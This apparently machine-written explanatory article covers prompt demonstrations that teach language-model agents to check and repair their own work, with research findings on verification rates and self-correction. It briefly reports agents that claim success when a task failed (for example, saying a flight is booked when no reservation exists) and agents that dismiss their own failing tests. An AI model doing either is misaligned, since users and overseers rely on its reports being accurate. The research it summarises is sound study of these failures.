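# Using examples of self-correction in prompts to make language-model agents check their own work

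## What does it mean to teach checking by example?

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, to carry out a task over several steps, such as fixing a bug, searching a database or booking a flight. It runs commands and reads the results. Agents make mistakes, and they would catch some of those mistakes if they tested their work before handing it over. Developers can tell an agent to do this. They can also include a worked example in its instructions, in which someone drafts an answer, checks it, finds a fault and corrects it, in the hope that the agent will do the same with its own task.

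This matters because people increasingly accept work they have not inspected. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent Claude Code that by the tenth approval request they are clicking without reviewing. Agents' own tests also miss many failures. On the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), where coding agents extend a program in stages, only about half of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

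### Agents, prompts and context

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It keeps no memory between calls and can only write out a request for a tool, not run one, as Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A program around the model, called the scaffold, sends it instructions and a description of each tool, runs the commands it outputs and passes back the results. (Hugging Face separates the scaffold from the "harness" that runs the loop. Anthropic uses the two words for the same thing, and the distinction rarely matters here.) Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* therefore defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

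A model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step. It starts with the prompt, which contains instructions, tool descriptions and perhaps some examples. The scaffold then adds the model's output and the tools' results, so late in a long task the prompt may be a small part of the context. Anthropic reports that models recall the contents of their context less accurately as it fills up, so an example near the top may have less effect on what the agent does at the end.

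A run's trajectory is the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations. A trajectory can end with the agent reporting success even though the task failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database may hold no reservation.

In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through its prompt alone, leaving its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. The standard vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, or worked example of the task, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper. On quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly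 zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with more. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from demonstrations or recognises a pattern it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes demonstrations as a way to activate knowledge the model already has, which is closer to recognition.

Most of those demonstrations paired an input with the right output, such as a question with its answer or an English sentence with its French translation. Showing a model how to work, including how to discover its own mistakes, requires a different kind of demonstration.

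### One task, two demonstrations

A developer could put the following correction demonstration in the prompt of an agent that writes small Python functions. The capitalised labels mark the parts.

```
TASK
Write parse_date(text). It turns a date written DD/MM/YYYY into
YYYY-MM-DD, and raises ValueError if no such date exists.

DRAFT
def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"

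CHECK
Try an ordinary date, then one that does not exist.
> parse_date("05/03/2024")
'2024-03-05'
> parse_date("31/02/2024")
'2024-02-31'

ERROR FOUND
February never has 31 days, so the second call should have raised
ValueError. The draft rearranges the text and ignores the calendar.

REWORK
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y").date().isoformat()

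RECHECK
> parse_date("05/03/2024")
'2024-03-05'
> parse_date("31/02/2024")
ValueError

STOP
Both results now match the task. Finished.
```

The code-only demonstration of the same task leaves out the story and keeps the result:

```
TASK
Write parse_date(text). It turns a date written DD/MM/YYYY into
YYYY-MM-DD, and raises ValueError if no such date exists.

ANSWER
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
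    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y").date().isoformat()
```

Both examples end in identical code, so they give the model the same good answer. If the model behaves differently on a new task depending on which example it was given, the cause is something the longer one adds. But the longer one adds a test, a mistake, an explanation of the mistake, and more text, so this comparison alone can't identify which of them caused the difference.

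Agents sometimes work like this without an example. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a trajectory in which the model GLM-5.2 has to complete a formal proof that addition is commutative. The agent writes a full proof, but the compiler rejects one step. The agent identifies the error, an assumption applied in the wrong direction, then rewrites that step, compiles again without error and stops.

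### Four ways to ask for checking

There are three alternatives to a correction demonstration for making an agent test its date parser, and the simplest is an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a closing line that tells the model to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and OpenAI gives developers a similar sentence about checking that the work satisfies the request. Without a demonstration, such a line is a zero-shot request and can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues noticed this about instructions in general. Someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, for example, may not know what the table should contain. "Verify your work" is similarly unclear, because an agent could satisfy it by rereading the draft or by testing the parser only on 5 March.

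The correction demonstration fills the gap by showing a check, in which the result of a particular call is compared with the result the task requires. Anthropic reports that worked examples in a prompt also shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its own reasoning. But an example always shows more than its author intended, and Anthropic advises varying examples so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. From the date parser example, a model might learn to test unlikely inputs, but it might equally learn to test only 31 February, or to write a careless first draft.

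If the scaffold requires a check, the model no longer decides whether to run one. Claude Code lets a user attach a script, known as a Stop hook, that runs when the agent tries to end its turn and keeps the turn from ending until the check passes. Anthropic describes written instructions as advisory and hooks as deterministic, although Claude Code lets the turn end after eight consecutive blocks. Developers can also split the work into separate calls to the model, one to draft, one to review the draft against criteria and one to refine it. For the date parser, the Stop hook script might contain twenty dates with their correct outputs, but someone has to write them, and an agent that takes on a different task every hour will seldom have such a script.

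Training changes the weights, so the model checks its work without a reminder in the prompt. Luo and colleagues let a smaller model produce a complete solution, then had a stronger model continue from there, checking and repairing it. They kept the runs that ended in correct work and trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part. Their training records are structured much like the correction demonstration above, but they needed about 7,500 for each model, whereas a prompt needs one or a few. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in their survey of earlier research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that many projects that trained models to criticise answers used more than 100,000 examples.

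Developers can combine all four, but using more of them is not always better. Anthropic advises users of its model Claude Opus 5 to delete verification instructions and old checking steps in the scaffold, because the model already checks its work unasked and the extra request makes it check too much. How much a demonstration can help depends on what the model would do without it.

### Starting a check, finding the error, fixing it

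"The agent checks its work" can mean several things, and an experiment that measures one may provide little evidence about the others. The definitions below are close to those of Luo and colleagues, who studied agents that work by typing commands into a terminal.

Checking starts from a candidate solution, which is the first complete piece of work the agent could hand in. In the demonstration, this is the draft. Tests the agent runs before it has a candidate are part of ordinary building and debugging.

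Initiation means starting a check on the candidate. Luo and colleagues count a check only if the agent gathers evidence, for instance by running the function or opening the file it produced. Writing "looks correct" does not count. They require little else, so an agent that tries `05/03/2024`, sees the right answer and stops has initiated a check.

It has not detected anything, though, and the draft still accepts 31 February. Detection means finding an error that is there, which depends on choosing a test that the faulty code will fail. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose own checks passed on implementations that then failed an independent evaluation. Luo and colleagues treat an error as detected once the output of a check exposes it, even if the agent doesn't notice at first. In *FeatureArc* the agents usually dismissed their own failing tests, so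 an agent can expose an error without acting on it.

Repair means fixing the error so that the finished work is correct. Suppose the agent notices that the draft accepts 31 February and adds a line rejecting any day above 30 in that month. The failed test now passes, but the draft still accepts 30 February. The agent detected the error but failed to repair it, and its own recheck found no problem.

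A false alarm is a check that reports an error in correct work. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks 2024 isn't a leap year might test the finished function with `29/02/2024` and expect a ValueError. The function returns `2024-02-29`, which is correct, but if the agent trusts its expectation over the result, it will "fix" the function and break it. Prompts can cause false alarms. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

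Written as rates, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

- Initiation rate = P(agent starts a check | a candidate exists)
- Detection rate = P(check reports an error | agent checks, candidate is wrong)
- Repair rate = P(final work is right | candidate is wrong, check reports an error)
- False-alarm rate = P(check reports an error | agent checks, candidate is right)

A check rescues a wrong candidate only if the agent starts it, it exposes the error and the repair works, so the chance of a rescue is the product of the chances of those three steps. Raising one of them may achieve little. In an invented example, an agent writes a hundred date parsers and gets forty wrong. It checks half of the parsers, including twenty of the wrong ones. The checks expose errors in ten of those, and the agent repairs five. A new prompt then makes it check every parser. If the added checks are as effective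 as the old ones, the number of parsers rescued doubles to ten. If the added checks all test only 5 March 2024, a date the faulty parsers handle correctly, the number stays at five even though the agent checks twice as many parsers.

Meanwhile the sixty correct parsers go through checks too. Should a tenth of them set off false alarms, and half of those alarms lead to a damaging edit, the agent breaks three functions that worked. Luo and colleagues put the whole account in one line:

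final accuracy = initial accuracy + (share turned from wrong to right) − (share turned from right to wrong)

A prompt that makes an agent check more often can therefore leave its final accuracy unchanged or even lower it. There may also be little room to increase how often agents check, since the agents that Luo and colleagues studied already checked nearly every candidate and still missed about four in ten of the wrong ones.

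### Where the feedback comes from

Examples of self-correction also differ in where the feedback comes from. Kamoi and colleagues divide self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement that uses the feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model produces all three without new information, as when an agent rereads its draft of `parse_date` and notices that the code never checks the date against a calendar. The demonstration shows correction with outside feedback, because the Python interpreter returned a result that the model did not write.

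In a survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself using only feedback that came from prompting it, except on tasks where checking an answer is unusually easy. Correction worked well when the model had reliable outside feedback. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, since models could generally use it once they had it. The survey mostly predates models trained to reason at length before answering, so its negative finding may be out of date. It still gives a reason to write demonstrations in which the agent runs something to check its work instead of only thinking again.

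Running code gives an agent a check that is only partly independent of the model. The interpreter shows what `parse_date("31/02/2024")` returns, but the agent chose that date and decided what the answer should be. If the agent never thinks to test an impossible February date, running the code won't show how the function handles one. Feedback from a person, or from tests that someone else wrote, is more independent, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that even a little of it can help. Coding agents that had submitted faulty work without noticing were told only that verification had failed. They repaired between a third and a half of those misses in one round, but they also broke things that had worked, and the regression rate rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agents had already been able to fix the faults they repaired, but hadn't known that those faults existed.

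## How often do agents already check their work, and why do they miss errors?

In the September 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, terminal agents checked nearly every candidate but missed many errors. They also repaired only about half of the errors their checks exposed.

### Finding the first candidate and replaying it

Ten agents each made three attempts at all 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. Six of the agents ran on models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other four ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. All ten used the same scaffold, a program called Terminus-2. One trajectory (the record of an attempt) went missing, which left 2,669.

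Benchmarks usually grade only the finished work. Luo and colleagues also wanted to grade the work as it stood before the agent checked it, so they had to find the first complete candidate in each trajectory. Three language models acting as judges read each trajectory, without seeing the final grade, and marked the command after which the agent first had something it could hand in. They also noted whether the agent then checked this candidate, and whether the check exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result (because it timed out, for example). When at least two judges gave exactly the same label, as they did for 96% of trajectories, Luo and colleagues used that label. The most accurate judge decided the rest. On 20 trajectories whose labels people had reviewed and corrected, the judges were right 77% to 87% of the time.

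The researchers then replayed each candidate by opening a fresh copy of the task's environment, rerunning the agent's recorded commands up to the marked point, and running the benchmark's official grader on the result. The replay worked for 98% of the candidates they tried. They then knew whether each candidate was right before the check, what the check reported, and whether the final work was right.

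In one of their illustrations, an agent writes a candidate script that must wait until a database is ready and then start another program. The agent tests it with a database address that includes a port number and gets an error saying that no database called "db:5432" exists. The script had treated the host and port as the database's name. The agent replaces its hand-written address parser with an existing library, runs the script again and stops. If it had tested only an address without a port, it might have missed the error.

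The researchers computed seven rates from these records. Three are the initiation, detection and repair rates defined earlier, and the other four measure how reliable a check's result is.

| Rate | Formula | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | P(agent starts a check, given that a candidate exists) | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| Usable result | P(check gives a usable result, given that the agent checks) | 99.36% | 98.8–100% |
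| Detection | P(check reports an error, given that the candidate is wrong) | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error-signal precision | P(candidate is wrong, given that the check reports an error) | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct pass | P(check reports no error, given that the candidate is right) | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Pass reliability | P(candidate is right, given that the check reports no error) | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
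| Repair | P(final work is right, given that the candidate is wrong and the check reports an error) | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

### What a passed check is worth

When a check reported an error, the candidate was nearly always wrong, but only about half of the candidates that passed were right. Although 90% of right candidates passed, most candidates were wrong to begin with, so many of the passes went to wrong ones. Out of 100 average candidates, 32 were right and 68 were wrong. About 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones passed, for a total of 55. A pass therefore still raises the chance that the work is right from 32% to a little over half.

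The low bar for what counts as a check also contributes. Under the labelling rules, an agent that lists a directory to confirm that its output file exists has checked its work, and if the file is there, the check has passed. The rules tell the judges not to mark such a check down for covering only one requirement. Counting such limited checks also helps to explain why initiation was so close to 100%. The agents nearly always looked at something relevant, which is much less than testing the work thoroughly.

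The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors. GPT-5.5 caught 49.6% of its wrong candidates and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 48.9%, while the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, caught 69.8%. The most likely reason is that weaker models make cruder mistakes, such as code that crashes when run, although Luo and colleagues did not test this. The order reversed for repair, with GPT-5.5 fixing 75.5% of the errors its checks exposed and Qwen3.5-9B only 23.7%.

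Across the ten agents, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. This does not show that a prompt which improves repair would raise accuracy to match, because more capable models write both better fixes and better first drafts, and successful repairs are part of final accuracy.

### One hundred wrong candidates

The averages allow a rough estimate of how many more repairs a better prompt could produce. If an agent produces 100 wrong candidates and checks all of them, it exposes errors in about 61 (100 × 0.6143) and repairs about 30 of those (61.43 × 0.4936). An equally skilled agent that checks only 40 of its 100 wrong candidates exposes errors in about 25 and repairs about 12. A prompt that made the second agent check every candidate could add about 18 repairs.

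An agent that already checks 99.5% of its candidates gains almost nothing from the same prompt, because the extra checks would repair only about one more candidate in every 700 wrong ones. Better tests or better fixes would help it far more, as the last two rows here show.

| Agent | Checks started | Errors detected | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 40% of the time | 40 | 25 | 12 |
| Checks 99.5% of the time | 99.5 | 61 | 30 |
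| Checks always | 100 | 61 | 30 |
| Checks always, detects 80% | 100 | 80 | 39 |
| Checks always, repairs 75% of detected errors | 100 | 61 | 46 |

The 75% in the last row is about the rate that GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 reached. The 80% is hypothetical, and no agent in the study reached it. The table also assumes that each rate can change while the others stay the same, which is optimistic because errors that are hard to detect may also be hard to fix.

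The calculation also omits later checks, because Luo and colleagues labelled only the first round of checks on the first candidate. Agents often checked again. On average, accuracy rose from 31.93% for first candidates to 57.34% for final work, a gain of 25 points. Multiplying out the rates for each agent shows that repairs of errors exposed in the first round account for only about 18 of those points. Most of the rest presumably came from repairing errors that the first round missed and a later one caught. The 61% figure therefore understates what agents find over a whole run, and the 30 repairs are a minimum.

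The definition of a candidate also inflates the gain. Any complete program counts as a candidate, even if the agent treats it as a first try, so a programmer would call some of the "repairs" ordinary debugging.

Some older models probably checked their work even less often than the agent that checks 40% of the time. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers to puzzles and exam questions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families used them in only 1% to 2% of outputs, compared with 73% for the DeepSeek-R1 family and 96% for Qwen3, both of which were trained in long reasoning. A model can use such a phrase without running a test, but the contrast suggests that the habit of checking came with that training. A demonstration that mainly teaches a model to start checking would have helped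 far more in 2024 than it would now.

### Does the scaffold make the agents check?

Luo and colleagues argue that the 99.53% describes the models more than the scaffold, Terminus-2, although a scaffold can push an agent into checking. Terminus-2 gives the model one terminal, and at each turn the model writes an analysis, a plan and some commands. The base prompt never tells it to verify finished work, run tests or inspect files. The scaffold also has no component that runs checks by itself, so the model chose to run every check the judges counted.

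This is decent evidence that the habit comes from the models themselves, but all of it is from a single scaffold. A terminal makes checking easy, since printing a file or running a program takes one line. An agent that books flights through three or four fixed tools may have no easy way to look at its own result. The labelling rules also exclude "confirmation prompts" from the checks that judges count, which suggests that the scaffold may ask agents to confirm that they have finished, and that question could itself prompt another check. Luo and colleagues accept that other scaffolds may change how often and in what ways agents check. Developers of a different kind of agent would do well to count its checks before assuming that it behaves like these ten.

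### Two ways to miss an error

An agent can check its work and still miss an error because it runs a test that the faulty work passes. It can also read text that contains the error and not flag it.

In Luo and colleagues' study, 39% of wrong candidates escaped detection, almost all because the chosen test did not expose the error. The study counted an error as detected once a check's output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it. It included these overlooked errors among the failed repairs but did not separate them from errors that agents noticed and fixed badly, so their number is unknown.

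Most earlier research concerns the second kind, intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has only its own answer to reread. The tasks are mostly mathematics and logic puzzles, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that act. They are still relevant because an example of self-correction in a prompt can easily show only someone rereading a draft and spotting the fault.

### Rereading without new evidence

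*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, reports the best-known negative result. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The test used 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers. Accuracy fell much further in other cases, such as GPT-3.5's drop from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The wrong options in such questions often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems seems to have pushed it towards one of them.

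Huang and colleagues traced several earlier reports of successful self-correction to the design of the experiments. Some had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. On another task, writing text that met set constraints, earlier researchers had reported a rise from 44% to 67%, but their review prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after correcting itself.

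That last result is a warning for tests of correction demonstrations. A demonstration often gives the model more information about the task as well as showing it how to check, and that information might account for all of the benefit. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues say that in a fair test, the first answer must be the best the model can give with the information that the correction step will use. By this standard, they found no reliable success from prompting alone, except on tasks where the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately, such as a question that asks for a list of names.

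In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle. Most of the solutions were wrong, and labels marked the first faulty step. In one, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and drops "hypochlorite" from the list halfway through. People who labelled such solutions agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, found the first mistake, or correctly said there was none, only 52.87% of the time.

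GPT-4 still failed on almost half of the solutions, even though each prompt contained three demonstrations of the task. When models judged every step separately instead of the whole solution at once, they also reported mistakes more often in solutions that contained none, since each extra check gave them another chance to see a fault that wasn't there.

Repair went better. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong and had it redo that step and continue from there. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the puzzle. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, 43.9% of wrong answers became right and 6.7% of right answers became wrong. The researchers calculated that, at these rates, a model that began at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but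 one that began at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

For these older models on these puzzles, the main obstacle was finding the mistake. Luo and colleagues' terminal agents had trouble both finding and fixing mistakes. This difference makes sense because redoing one step of a short puzzle is easier than fixing a program, and a terminal can show an error without showing where it came from.

### The same error as somebody else's

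A model that misses an error may not know enough to recognise it, or it may know enough and never apply the knowledge to its own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. Tsui took a wrong answer, such as "the answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 makes, and showed it to models in two ways. In one version the error appeared in the user's message. In the other it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the model's blind spot as:

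blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply) ÷ (accuracy when the same error is in the user's message)

A blind spot score of 0 means that the model corrects its own errors as well as the user's, and a score of 1 means that it corrects the user's and never its own. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reached the right answer to mathematics problems 65.2% of the time when the user had made the error and 1.9% of the time when the error seemed to be its own, which gives a score of 0.97. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average score was 0.645. These models evidently could correct many of the errors, because they did so when someone else appeared to have made them.

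When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply and let the model continue, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that models reached when the error was the user's. "But" and "However" had a smaller benefit. Of this report's three steps, these models failed at initiation, since they did not begin to re-examine what they had written without a cue such as "Wait".

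Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example answer used to train ordinary chat models contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while the typical answer in two collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and in some cases a slightly negative one.

Tsui says that the 64.5% comes from errors inserted by the experimenter and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. Tsui also tested three small models on errors they had made on their own. When shown those errors as if the user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that share. They did not correct the rest even when the errors were attributed to the user, and may have lacked the knowledge to do so.

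Results from Lu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave each model a problem with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Even when the same model had produced the answer, the prompt presented it as material to judge, so the blind spot should not have applied. Models still gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by unrelated models. As models became better at solving problems, they became *more* likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had produced. The simplest explanation is that a model which misunderstood a problem the first time tends to misunderstand it again when it checks. Presenting the answer as someone else's will not fix that misunderstanding, but giving the model a test result might.

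Some results are more encouraging about models' ability to correct themselves partway through a solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models begin a solution, inserted an error and had them continue. In one problem, Llama 3.3 70B used an altered overtime rate of 1.5, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the question. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 recovered almost fully on GSM8K, scoring 89.3% with the inserted errors and 96.4% without them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smallest model tested fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues point out that inserted errors may be unusually easy to notice.

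In the same study, QwQ, an early reasoning model, scored 66.4% when it continued an altered solution that it had begun itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written the beginning. Its tendency to check seemed to depend on the style of the text it was continuing. Text already in a model's context, including the prompt, can apparently suppress checking as well as encourage it.

### Moving a claim out of the agent's thoughts

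Chat models receive their context as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the assistant (the model itself), a tool, or the system, which carries the developer's instructions. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much these labels affect whether an agent points out an error. They placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the agent's own thoughts, kept only the cases where the agent continued without correcting it, and then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they repeated the claim verbatim before asking for the audit, either in a message from the user, in a tool's result, or in a system message marked as memory. Another language model judged whether the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

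The experiment covered 12 settings, each pairing one of nine models with one type of problem, with 30 problems per setting. In 10 of the 12, at least one of the new positions produced a statistically significant increase in explicit correction, and the best position in each setting added between 23 and 93 percentage points. The increase remained significant in nine settings after a stricter adjustment for the number of comparisons. The two settings without a significant effect already had high rates of correction at the start. The best position was the memory message in most of the mathematics settings and the user message in logic puzzles.

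Final answers did not improve in the same way. Chen and colleagues checked them for two large models on mathematics:

| Where the wrong claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B rejected it | Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly | Llama-3.3-70B rejected it | Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own thought only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
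| Also in a tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a memory message | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

When the wrong claim appeared in its own thoughts, Llama never pointed out the error, yet it gave the right final answer 70% of the time because it reworked the problem without saying so. When the claim appeared in a memory message, Llama pointed out the error in most cases, but its final answers were, if anything, less accurate. None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant. Thirty problems per condition are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy, but the results show no accuracy gain comparable to the increase in explicit correction.

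Chen and colleagues tested whether the memory message helped only because its extra copy of the claim pointed the agent to the right place. Repeating the claim inside the agent's thoughts raised explicit correction by only 7 points, against 53 for the memory message. Putting plain brackets around the claim raised it by 17. General warnings did very little. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B identified the false claim in 3.3% of cases, fewer than with the ordinary request for an audit. The researchers conclude that the model can check the claim but has trouble treating a line in its own reasoning as something separate that it could reject.

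They also argue that the role label matters more than the word "Wait", because in nearly every setting a user message containing only the claim worked at least as well as one that began with "Wait". This does not quite overturn Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own reply, where it worked without a change of role, and measured correct answers instead of explicit rejections. Tsui also compared what the two interventions did inside two small models and found almost no overlap, so it seems more likely that there are two separate ways to get a model to recheck its work.

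The method is of limited practical use because somebody has to know which claim is wrong before moving it, and an agent that already knew would not need the method. It also depends on the model doubting what it reads. When Qwen2.5-72B was instructed, in one added sentence, to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the model adopted the false claim in 70% of cases, up from 3.3%.

### Demonstrations that only reread

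Without tool calls, the `parse_date` demonstration would follow the draft with something like "Let me read this again. Wait, the code never checks the date against a calendar," and go straight to the corrected version. A demonstration like this would be shorter and easier to write, and it would look like careful work.

An example of rereading might well help an older model that seldom looked back, given the effect of a single "Wait" in Tsui's experiment. It would teach a terminal agent of the kind Luo and colleagues studied a weaker habit than the one it has, because that agent already runs commands to check its work, and rereading would not count as a check under their rules. The example also doesn't show how to find an error, which is the hard part. Its author already knew where the error was, but an agent has to find its own, and the models Tyen and colleagues tested often could not, even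 with three examples to follow.

None of these experiments placed a correction demonstration in an agent's prompt and measured the result, so the following advice is an inference. A demonstration should pick out one specific claim about the draft and check it against evidence from outside the model, for example "The task requires an error for impossible dates, and this call returned 2024-02-31." A line like "I should double-check my work" contains no specific claim or evidence, and resembles the general warnings that helped so little with Qwen2.5-72B.

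An agent may not react to evidence in a tool's result. When Chen and colleagues put the wrong claim in a tool message, Llama-3.3-70B rejected it in only 3.3% of cases. But their tool message repeated the error, whereas a real test returns new information that conflicts with it, and Kamoi and colleagues found that models generally make good use of reliable feedback once they have it. A demonstration in the prompt can help by showing the tool's output and then someone reading it, comparing it with the task and saying what is wrong.

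For agents that already check nearly everything, the most useful part of the example is probably the choice of test. Most of them would run `parse_date` on some date without being told to, but a demonstration is worth including if it leads them to try an invalid date like 31 February.

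## Why would a model copy a way of working from its prompt?

An example of self-correction involving dates can help a flight-booking agent only if the agent copies the way of working, not the dates. Language models pick up ways of working from their context. Researchers explain this by how models are trained, by circuits inside them, or by treating a model as if it were inferring what kind of author wrote the text. All three explanations also apply to text the agent wrote, and on a long task the agent's own turns soon outnumber the examples in the prompt.

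### Continuing the document

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. Its predictions are more accurate when they fit the kind of document it is given. For example, cooking instructions are likely to follow a list of ingredients, and test results are likely to follow a proposed code change on a programmers' forum. Later training on human ratings and task success makes some continuations more likely, but the model still produces one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it.

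For an agent, the document is the transcript so far. If the transcript opens with the `parse_date` demonstration, where a check follows the draft, the agent is more likely to write a check after finishing its own draft. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent why checking is worthwhile. The account doesn't predict how much of the demonstrated behavior the agent will copy. It could continue the pattern by writing the heading CHECK and running one easy test, or by looking for the input most likely to break the draft.

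### Copying inside the network

The simplest kind of copying has a known mechanism, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced in small models. It relies on attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier parts of its context. One head attaches to each token some information about the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier place where the current token appeared. It then makes whatever came next in that place likelier to come next now. In symbols:

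[A][B] … [A] → [B]

When A is followed by B in a prompt and A appears again, an induction head promotes B. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat". This works for any A and B, including pairs that weren't in the training data.

Literal copying would give a flight-booking agent the heading CHECK and perhaps the date 31 February, but not a suitable test. Olsson and colleagues suggest that related circuits complete patterns more loosely, so the earlier pair only has to resemble the new one. If the demonstration's draft corresponds to the earlier A and the agent's own draft to the new A, the continuation would be a check that suits the new task.

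The evidence for this looser version is weaker. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed just when the models suddenly became better at using earlier context. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of that ability, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences after the researchers disabled their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. These experiments tested token prediction and do not show that the same heads copy a way of working that has several steps.

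Copying can also work against what the copied text means. After a tool call fails, a scaffold normally leaves the call and its error message in the context so that the agent can learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the probability of making the failed call again rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. This separates two effects on the log-probability of repeating the call:

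total change = effect of having the call in the context + effect of marking it as failed

Having the call in the context accounted for 83% of the change. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the harm, but telling the model not to repeat the call removed none.

In that experiment, a program created the failures by altering correct calls, so they were often errors the models would not have made. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested moves that the models had chosen themselves. Models were less likely to repeat a failed move when it stayed in the context than when it was deleted, although they still repeated many such moves. The copying effect is therefore probably strongest for errors the model would not make itself. The faulty draft in a correction demonstration usually contains such an error, so a small model might copy the fault along with the check.

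### Inferring the kind of author

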